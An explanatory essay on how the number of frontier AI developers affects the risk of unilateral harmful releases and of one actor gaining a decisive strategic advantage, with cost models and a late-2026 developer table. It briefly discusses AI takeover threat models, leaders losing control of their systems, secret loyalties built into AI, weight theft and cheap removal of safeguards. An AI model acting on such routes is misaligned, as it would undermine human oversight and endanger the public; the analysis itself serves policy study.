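# How the number of actors able to train frontier AI affects unilateral action and decisive strategic advantage

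## The two risks and why the number of developers matters

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Only a few organisations train them, because training takes huge amounts of computing power and data, as well as specialised staff. The number of organisations able to do this affects two risks. The more developers can build a dangerous system, the greater the chance that one of them will release it against the judgement of all the others. But if there are very few, one of them may find it easier to pull so far ahead that nobody else can resist it. A merger of two laboratories or a new publicly funded AI project changes the number of developers, and so may lower one risk while raising the other.

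### What training a frontier model takes

Training adjusts the millions or billions of internal numbers in a neural network, called weights or parameters, until the network does well on examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with over 100 independent experts on its writing team, describes the stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, which takes a lot of labour. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the network with examples of good answers and with rewards for good outputs. This stage needs less computing but many more people. The resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of US dollars.

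A developer's total costs are much larger, because it also pays to run experiments and serve customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing resources ("compute") and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The finances of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI.

Much of this spending comes before any customer pays. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that such fixed costs favour firms that can fund huge projects themselves, or book scarce chips and data-centre space years ahead. The advantage also builds on itself, because compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' money pays for the next data centres. Research groups outside this loop can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or check what the leading firms report about their own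 models.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers that it places at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its central estimates range from the equivalent of 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips for SpaceXAI to about 1.7 million for OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A developer that can afford to rent enough hardware can therefore reach the frontier without building its own data centres.

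### When one actor goes ahead alone

Suppose five laboratories each build a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that banks and hospitals run on. Four conclude that a public release would do more harm than good, and withhold their models. The fifth sincerely believes that defenders would gain more than attackers, so it releases its model, which exposes banks and hospitals to attack even though the other four held back.

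Unilateralist risk is the chance that at least one actor takes a harmful step that the others would have refused to take. An actor here is a company, state or other body that can take the step without anyone else's consent.

The software example resembles a real case. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to a small group of large technology companies, so they could strengthen their systems before attackers had similar tools. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a model that could match Mythos in cybersecurity, and was planning a phased release of a specialised security system. Both companies leaned towards caution, but neither could decide for the other, or for anyone else with a comparable model. Just Security argued more generally that safeguards work as a strategy only if every model that gains the dangerous capability has them, including Chinese open-source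 models.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a reckless release can happen without bad luck or bad character. In one of their examples, any of twenty nations can cool the earth by spraying sulphate aerosols into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everybody. All twenty may want what is best for the world, and their estimates may be right on average. But the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the larger the group, the further above the truth that estimate is likely to be.

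The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a harmful step on its own judgement, someone takes it too often. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. Bostrom and colleagues also give a historical example. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859 one grazier, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two sent from England, expecting that they "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

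The curse applies to harmful steps. When a step is beneficial, a large group helps, because someone will probably take it even if a few members are too timid. Giving every actor a veto does not solve the problem, because the most pessimistic actor then decides, and the group errs by blocking good steps.

### When one actor pulls away

Now suppose that one laboratory, or the state that controls it, develops AI systems that do most of its research, a year before any rival can. It uses them to design weapons and cyberattacks that its rivals cannot counter, then tells the rest of the world which AI projects may continue. That actor has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for it to dominate the world.

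The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his definition: "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This definition sets a very high bar. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political outcomes it wanted.

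Even the short American monopoly on nuclear weapons is a disputed example of a decisive strategic advantage. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

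The usual reason for expecting AI to give a decisive strategic advantage, when the atomic bomb may not have, is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the reasoning of those who expect this process to produce a dominant power. In their view, once AI systems do most AI research, the speed of progress depends on how good those systems are. The leader has the best systems, so it moves fastest, and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader then uses the same systems to develop military technology.

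Amadori and colleagues describe this as one of three schools of thought. Those in the second expect the leader to lose control of its own systems, and those in the third expect AI to replace much human work without overturning the balance of power.

### The simple argument and what it assumes

Put the two risks together with rising costs and a short argument follows.

1. Training a frontier model costs more each year, so fewer actors can do it. This assumes that cost decides who can build.
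2. With fewer actors there are fewer separate judgements that can go wrong, so unilateralist risk falls. This assumes that the actors judge independently.
3. With fewer rivals to keep up with the leader, the chance of a decisive strategic advantage rises. This assumes that a small field means a large lead.

Versions of this trade-off are common in the literature. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that only a handful of large companies and government institutions can afford to work at the frontier, and noted that so small a group might coordinate more easily on responsible development but would raise concerns about public oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that by 2024 only the four or five biggest technology companies, and companies that had compute partnerships with them, could work at the frontier. Bostrom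 (2017), discussing openness in AI research, noted that a large enough pool of competitors probably contains at least one team willing to proceed without adequate safeguards, but that close competition makes it less likely that one developer can monopolise the benefits.

All three assumptions are shaky, though not equally so.

Cost limits who can build frontier models more than it limits who can reach any fixed level of capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. Under the access effect, the cost of training a model of a given performance falls over time, so more actors can reach that performance. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more performance over time, which also benefits the biggest spenders and can keep them ahead. The number of actors at the frontier can therefore shrink while the number able to build last year's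 frontier model grows. If last year's model was already dangerous, the growing number is the greater concern.

Followers can also reduce the cost through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation cannot directly advance the frontier but can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from models whose weights are secret. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

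In the model behind the unilateralist's curse, actors judge independently, each with its own random error. If all five laboratories rely on the same safety test and the test is wrong, they will all make the same mistake, and cutting their number to two achieves little.

Actors who know about the curse can correct for it. A laboratory can consider that, if it were the only one in favour of a release, it would most likely have overestimated the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues show that an actor who reasons this way will demand stronger evidence before going ahead, and more of it the larger the group. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* goes further, calling it a misconception that the curse affects agents however they reason. That seems right in theory but is less reassuring in practice, since a company with a product to sell has reasons not to think this through.

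**The claim that a small field means a large lead** looks like the weakest of the three, because two firms can be evenly matched and one firm can be far ahead of many rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had about 1.7 million and 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with error ranges that largely overlap. Compute is only one component of a lead, but the top two of the five developers are roughly tied on it, which suggests that no single firm is far ahead.

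The assumption is more accurate when there are very few developers, because going from two to one removes the last competitor of similar strength, whatever the gap between them was.

### Misjudgement, racing and abuse of power

Arguments about the number of developers often run together three different kinds of wrongdoing or error, and each responds differently when the number changes.

In the unilateralist's curse, a developer takes a step because it mistakenly believes that the step is good for the world. It would change its mind if it knew better, so shared evidence and consultation can help.

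A developer in a race may knowingly cut corners on safety because a rival would otherwise finish first. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and reduce safety precautions in order to win. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill. Bostrom gives the example of a finished system that needs six more months of work to make it safe. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead would lose first place to someone less careful. Telling the second developer that its system is unsafe does not help much, because it may already know. The pressure comes largely from the nearest rival, so two closely matched firms may race as hard as five.

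Abuse of power happens after a race, or without one, when a developer uses its lead against everybody else. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would follow if Western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A single project would face less pressure to race, at least against other Western projects. But it could more easily keep its best systems for itself, because no competitor would be pushing it to sell them. Someone inside could also more easily build a secret loyalty to a person or faction into the AI, because fewer outside experts would be able to detect it. Forethought counts both among the reasons a merger would raise the risk of a coup.

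The laboratory that released its model against the advice of four others could fit either of the first two descriptions. It may have misjudged the release, thinking that defenders would benefit, or it may have been racing because it feared losing customers to a competitor. Merging all five laboratories would remove the rivalry among them and replace five judgements with one, but it would also create a body with far more power to abuse.

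The two risks also require counting different developers. A developer in fifth place can release a dangerous model, and so can one in fiftieth place once the access effect has brought the capability within its budget. Only a leader can gain a decisive advantage, and only rivals close behind can prevent it. Anyone judging a change in the number of developers therefore has to establish first which actors to count, for which step, and whether that number is rising or falling. They then have to estimate how likely one actor is to go ahead alone, how competition affects everyone's caution, and how likely a leader is to pull far ahead of the others. They can then weigh one risk against the other and apply the result to proposals for merging or adding developers and to the partial slowdown of AI development in 2026.

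## How to count the actors

The actors to count are those who can take a given action without anyone else's consent, so the number depends on the action. In late 2026, three companies had models at the top of the public rankings, but anyone with enough hardware could download and modify a model some months behind. Three is therefore the right count for some actions and far too low for others.

### What the step requires

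Training a new frontier model takes the most chips, staff and time, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights can release them, and that may include an employee or a thief.

A company might let its AI systems design and run most of their successor's training, with few people watching. This risky kind of training falls somewhere in between, because the company needs a strong model to start from and plenty of compute but may not have to repeat the pre-training.

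Many more actors can modify an open-weight model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) noted that small teams with access to the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards. Hardware still limits who can do this. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. That rules out most hobbyists, but not a university or a criminal group that can rent a cluster.

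Some companies on public leaderboards modify other developers' models. The *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, includes Multiverse Computing's Quasar 438B, which builds on GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Multiverse's place on the list shows that it can modify a model, but not that it could train one from scratch.

### Where to draw the line

Counting the best few models by rank suits questions about dominance. But a count of the top three is always three, whether the fourth model is one point behind or thirty. The order also changes quickly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index on 22 September 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon later passed it by a point, and by late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year, but no later lead lasted much more than three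 months.

For unilateralist risk, an absolute capability threshold is better than one based on rank, because a low-ranked model can also be dangerous. The number of developers above such a threshold can rise quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported in July that six developers had a model scoring above 50 on its index, up from two in early June.

Counts from different dates can be compared only if the scale stays the same, though, and this index's scale has changed. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in July, while its successor GLM-5.3 scores 32 on the current version, so July's count of six cannot be compared with any count above 50 today. The index also averages nine evaluations across knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, which can hide the skill that matters. Artificial Analysis cautions that the index may not fit every use. A test of cyberattack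 skills, for example, is a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks.

Bernardi and colleagues point out a practical problem with absolute thresholds. The access effect lets more small actors cross any fixed threshold each year, and one day individuals might too. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that rules based on relative performance may stay workable for longer, though they would miss dangerous models further down the ranking.

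Training compute is useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, but it is a poor measure of capability. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from the developer now called SpaceXAI, took 5 × 10^26 operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, though it labels both figures speculative. GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would have excluded the more capable model.

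A threshold of 10^26 training operations would miss some frontier models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25 since June. Even that would have missed Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored within five points of GPT-5 with an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 training operations.

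backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that this undermines agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply on the same page pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. So a 10^26 line may still catch the very best models, but it is a bad way to count everyone who can build a dangerous one.

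Some developers have proposed pretraining loss as a measure of capability. It measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A count based on loss could therefore miss a developer whose gains came from reinforcement learning.

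### Company, state or team

The right level for counting actors is the lowest one at which a single decision is enough to take the step in question. For releasing weights, that is usually the company. A state counts as the actor if it can order the step, or if nobody can take it without the state's permission.

A government may have months to notice and stop a big training run in a known data centre, but a company can publish weights in an afternoon. It therefore makes sense to count companies for quick, irreversible steps, and both companies and states for slow ones. For a decisive strategic advantage, the state may matter most, because it could take over a laboratory or pool the resources of several. The three leading developers are all American, so they might count as one actor on that view, although Epoch AI assigns Google DeepMind's models to both the United States and the United Kingdom.

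A state and its companies are separate actors only if each could act without the other. Otherwise, counting both means counting the same laboratory twice.

A group inside a company is an actor if it can start a training run or copy the weights without approval. Outsiders know little about which groups can do this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic concedes that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs, and proposes publishing how labs divide their compute and how well they oversee their AI agents. Such figures would help to show whether a small team could carry out a large project unnoticed.

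### The developers in late 2026

The table lists every developer with a model that scored 30 or more on Artificial Analysis's index in autumn 2026, plus the highest-ranked developers outside the United States and China. Scores can differ by a point between editions of the index, so the developers at exactly 30 are borderline.

| Country | Developer | Best model and score | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
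| United States | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | First in late November |
| | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62 | Most compute of any developer in late 2025 |
| | Google | Gemini 4 Neon: 61 | Back in the top three on 30 September |
| | Meta | Muse Wonder Full: 50 | Among the five frontier developers by compute |
| | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7: 35 | Among the same five; within six points of the leader in July |
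| | Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small: 31 | Also releases open-weight models |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | Kimi K3 ranked third in July |
| | Alibaba | Qwen4 Max: 43 | Second among Chinese developers |
| | Tencent | Hy4: 35 | Level with SpaceXAI |
| | DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash: 32 | Open-weight |
| | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 32 | Open-weight |
| | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 30 | Open-weight |
| | Ant Group | Ling 3.1 Flash: 30 | Borderline |
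| France | Mistral | Mistral Large 4: 26 | Best outside the United States and China |
| United Arab Emirates | Institute of Foundation Models | K2 Horizon: 18 | Far behind the leaders |
| South Korea | Upstage | Solar Pro 4: 14 | Far behind the leaders |

How close China is to the United States depends on the measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. On the scores above, the best Chinese model is 29 per cent below the best American one. Percentages mean little on scales like these because a point does not represent a fixed amount of capability. Lag in months is easier to interpret. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

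The same list of developers gives a different count for each step.

| Step | Count in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Train a model within five points of the leader | 3 have done it: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceXAI also have the compute to try. |
| Run a risky kind of training on a model above 40 points | At least 6: the same three, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba. The number of teams inside them that could do it is unknown. |
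| Release the weights of a model at 30 points or more | 13 developers, plus anyone with a leaked or stolen copy. At least three have already done it. |
| Modify an open-weight model | Anyone who can download the files and pay for the chips. |

Six is the minimum number of actors able to do risky training, because an outsider could also start from an open-weight model. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Leaderboards can understate what is available, because developers' older models drop out of the rankings. For example, Kimi K3 is missing from Artificial Analysis's late-November scores, but people who downloaded it still have it.

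### When the actors are unequal

A plain count treats a giant and a straggler alike. The effective number of actors corrects for this by weighting each one by its share of some resource, such as compute. Square each share, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four developers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the compute, the squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01. These add up to 0.30, and 1 divided by 0.30 is about 3.3, so the field is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal developers. The result would be 4 if each developer had 25 per cent, and close to 1 if one had nearly everything. Economists call the sum of squares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge how concentrated a market is.

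If any two of these four developers merge, a plain count falls to three, but the effective number depends on which two merge. It falls to 2.9 if the two smallest merge and to 1.9 if the two largest do.

The effective number also works with rough data. Epoch AI's compute estimates for the five frontier developers at the end of 2025 give an effective number between 4.0 and 4.6, wherever Anthropic and Meta fall between SpaceXAI, which had the least compute, and OpenAI, which had the most. The five therefore had fairly similar amounts of compute.

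The effective number is useful for judging whether one actor could dominate, but not for assessing unilateralist risk, where even the developer with 10 per cent of the compute counts as a whole actor. The formula is also not valid for index scores, because they are not shares.

### Errors that distort the count

Public rankings leave out unreleased models. In early September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google's flagship model had still not appeared. By 30 September, Artificial Analysis ranked Google among the top three again. A count of released models at the start of the month would have missed a company that was weeks from the frontier. Such an omission usually shows up later as a sudden jump in the rankings.

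Unreleased models can also make the field look more even than it is. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November, the last of them well above Fable 5.2 in overall capability. OpenAI has also disclosed an unreleased model from November. The three-way contest at the top of the public table may be less close when unreleased models are counted.

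Another mistake is to treat customers of one cloud provider as independent. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, and a provider that hosts two laboratories could halt training at both. Some providers also compete with their customers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, describes Meta and SpaceX as renting out spare capacity while keeping the option to take it all back for their own researchers. The dependence becomes visible when a provider reclaims its chips and delays a customer's training, or when one outage stops two laboratories at once. It matters much less for releasing weights, because a provider cannot recall a model that is already public by cutting off the laboratory that released it.

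Holders of leaked or stolen copies are the easiest actors to miss. Bernardi and colleagues recount that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request. Each of those researchers could have released it, so Meta was not the only actor to count for release. A thief can also release or modify a model, but probably can't train its successor. If an organisation's model is far better than its known compute and staff could explain, that is a warning sign of theft but not proof, since an organisation that had distilled someone else's model could look the same from outside.

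## How to tell whether the number is rising or falling

Whether the number of developers is rising or falling depends on which cost limits it. Reaching the frontier is getting more expensive, while reaching a fixed level of capability is getting cheaper. People who disagree about whether AI development is concentrating or spreading are often talking about different costs, and both can be right.

### The cost of reaching the frontier

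*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Ben Cottier and colleagues, gives the most detailed estimate of the first cost. It covers 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most compute when it came out. For each model, it adds the cost of electricity to the value that the chips, servers and networking lost during the final training run. This total grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew almost equally fast, at 2.5 times a year.

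GPT-4, from March 2023, was the most expensive model in the data, at $40 million. Extending the trend from there gives about $1 billion for the most expensive publicly announced model by the start of 2027. The ends of the confidence interval give roughly $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion. All of these estimates assume that the trend, measured up to 2023, has continued since.

A newcomer would need far more money than the final training run costs. The $40 million for GPT-4 covers only the wear on hardware that cost about $800 million to buy. Including experiments and failed attempts, total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely.

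Renting compute spares a developer the $800 million, but the rental price depends on how far ahead the developer can commit. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which shows that the company used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. Anthropic has also signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. A start-up that cannot make such commitments has to pay the higher short-term price for all its compute.

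Total spending on compute has grown faster than the 2.4-fold trend. Anthropic's bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 compares with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year. These figures include inference, the computing used to answer customers, so they cannot simply replace the 2.4-fold figure. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of about $9.7 billion in total expenses. The $4.1 billion is a hundred times the cost of GPT-4's final training run, but it covers a year of research and several models.

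The yearly cost of research is a better guide to the number of actors than the cost of a single training run. A company that could afford one big run but not the research behind the next one would be at the frontier for only a few months.

### The cost of reaching a fixed capability

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of the second cost. A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute. The price and quality of chips determine how many operations, *b*, that money buys:

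b = f_h(i)

The quality of the algorithms then determines what performance, *p*, those operations produce:

p = f_a(b)

Putting one function inside the other gives performance directly as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

Pilz and colleagues call f_c "compute investment efficiency". Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same investment buys more performance each year.

On a graph of performance against investment, progress raises the whole curve. The access effect is the horizontal distance between the old curve and the new one, and the performance effect is the vertical distance. Both effects come from the same shift, so chips or algorithms that help small developers catch up with last year's models also help the largest developers improve on them.

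The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Better chips and better algorithms account for nearly all of this fall. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed about every nine months. Together, these cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

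*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year for today's general-purpose models. It combines results from many tests into one scale to compare models that were never run on the same test. Estimates of this kind may be too high, because developers sometimes tune newer models to well-known tests, and test questions end up in training data. But even if efficiency improved only threefold a year, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost under $40 million three years later.

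Epoch AI used trends in investment and in how compute is spread among developers to project that the number of notable models above any given compute threshold will grow at an accelerating rate. The projection probably undercounts the models above a threshold, because as the threshold falls further behind the frontier, a smaller share of the models above it are notable enough to be recorded.

Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest investors to discover each dangerous capability first, and everyone else to reach it later. They add that when performance has a ceiling, the leader eventually has little left to improve and the followers narrow the gap, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits, which passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s. When AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, slightly better performance may bring most of the rewards.

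They also distinguish performance, which rises smoothly, from capabilities, which can appear abruptly. A follower whose test scores improve a little each month may therefore suddenly gain the ability to break into a hospital's network. A projection of the number of dangerous actors has to allow for such jumps, even if costs fall smoothly.

### A follower with a fixed budget

Suppose that training a frontier model costs $1 billion today and that this cost grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. Efficiency grows sixfold a year, and every developer shares the gains. One follower spends a constant $50 million a year on training.

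The leader's spending and its efficiency multiply together, so its effective compute (operations adjusted for better algorithms) grows 2.4 × 6 = 14.4 times a year. The follower is behind by a factor of 20, because it spends a twentieth as much. Its lag is the time the leader needed to grow by that factor:

lag = ln(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ ln(14.4)

Today the lag is ln(20) ÷ ln(14.4), or 1.1 years. Three years from now the leader spends $13.8 billion, 276 times as much as the follower, and the lag is 2.1 years.

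The follower still becomes steadily more capable and eventually matches each of the leader's models, but it falls further behind. Each year its $50 million buys six times as much as the year before, so it can match today's frontier model after 1.7 years. It then takes about a year and a half to cover each further year of the leader's progress.

If the leader stopped today, the follower would need 1.7 years to catch up. This is longer than the 1.1-year lag suggests because the leader made the same progress with a growing budget.

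The example also shows that one trend can increase the number of organisations able to build today's frontier model while reducing the number able to build the latest one. If five organisations can spend $1 billion and a hundred can spend $50 million, then in 1.7 years all hundred can build today's frontier model, with whatever dangers it has. By then the latest frontier model costs $4.3 billion, which some of the five may be unable to pay.

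The calculation leaves out cheaper chips, which would help the follower somewhat. It also assumes that performance depends only on effective compute and, more importantly, that the follower gets the leader's methods without delay.

### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, a low figure that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan attributes to rapid progress in algorithms.

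An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or a month on 100,000 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million to $210 million. Hundreds of companies could afford that, and it is at most about 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter.

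The price of a final run therefore does not explain why so few developers are at the frontier. But someone with $200 million could not necessarily train a Claude model, because the figure assumes that the buyer already knows Anthropic's methods. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers, though he has no access to their data. He also stressed that compute remains important to AI research.

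Finding better methods takes a lot of experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which researchers think of ideas and compute tests them:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, a follower with as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the research compute progresses at about 35 per cent of the leader's rate. With a tenth of both, it progresses at 10 per cent. The exponents are one modeller's choice, but it is plausible that a company that has to invent everything for itself cannot keep up with far fewer resources.

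So the barrier has moved from the final training run to the research before it. This makes the barrier less secure in one respect, because research is easier to copy than a data centre. An engineer who changes jobs can take along an idea that made a training run three times cheaper.

Some methods help a small developer less, even when it knows them, because their benefit grows with the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times more efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times more efficient. If many improvements work like this, part of the sixfold gain in the example above is available only to developers with large training runs, and the follower's lag grows faster than the formula predicts.

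In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and that matching it with methods developed since would take about 10^26. He also guesses that Anthropic's next large model, due to start training in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27. If he is roughly right, matching an existing frontier model now takes a third of the compute used to train it, while the next frontier model will take five times as much. These are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

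Unmonitored clusters could also lead to an undercount of actors. Caputo (2025) pointed out that regulators could see which companies were scaling up pre-training by tracking scarce chips and energy. But a run of 10^26 operations that takes a month on 100,000 chips takes four months on 25,000, and the smaller cluster is easier to miss.

### Ways round the cost

Real followers have done better than the one in the example. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Chinese firms earn on average about a thirtieth as much as the two American ones. If training budgets were proportional to AI revenue, the formula would put the Chinese firms about 15 months behind. The actual lag averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025, and the best open-weight models of 2026, many of them Chinese, are about four months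 behind the best closed ones.

Revenue is a poor guide to the budgets of Alibaba and Tencent, which can pay for training with money from their other businesses. Chinese developers may also be unusually efficient. But the difference between 15 months and four to seven months is large, probably partly because followers get some of what they need without paying for it.

**Open weights** are the most important route because they remove the cost of training. In the example, a follower with $50 million needs 1.7 years to match today's frontier. If someone else releases an equally good model after four months, the follower can match it then with only enough chips to run the model. The same is true for everyone else, including people who could never have trained a model.

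Open-weight models may lag further behind in the skills that matter most. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the general gap widened slightly between October 2025 and June 2026. Defenders still have little time. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill in January, anyone with the hardware may have it by August.

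A downloaded model can also be a starting point for further training. Kaplan's data, as Radar Digital describes them, show how much capability a developer can gain without a better pre-trained model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Anthropic did not test all the models under the same settings, so small differences mean little. Still, the pattern suggests that a follower could download a good base model, skip the expensive pretraining and spend its whole budget on reinforcement learning.

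**Training on a rival's outputs**, or distillation, requires nothing from the rival except access to its service. It saves the follower much of the work of creating good training examples, but the follower still needs a base model and chips. The leader can slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or by withholding its best model from the public, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos.

**Theft** of the weights is the only way for a follower to catch up with the leader immediately. Unless the thief can also train successors, the stolen model will be a year behind after a year, and an open-weight model may have overtaken it by then. But one good copy may be enough for a single cyberattack, so theft adds more to the number of actors who can do harm than to the number who can compete.

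**Published methods** reduce the cost of every later training run, but the follower has to supply the chips. They shorten the follower's lag for longer than a stolen model does, because they allow it to keep pace instead of catching up once. Researchers who leave for another company have a similar effect, since they take knowledge with them that no security system can remove.

These ways of copying a frontier model add many actors who can release or modify a dangerous model, but few who can lead, because copying depends on someone else training the model first. The cost of frontier training is therefore a weak guide to the risk of unilateral action, even where it is a good guide to who might dominate.

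### Money, chips and power

Frontier training will be as expensive as the trend suggests only if the leading developers can keep buying more compute. They could run short of money, chips or electricity, and each shortage would affect the number of developers differently.

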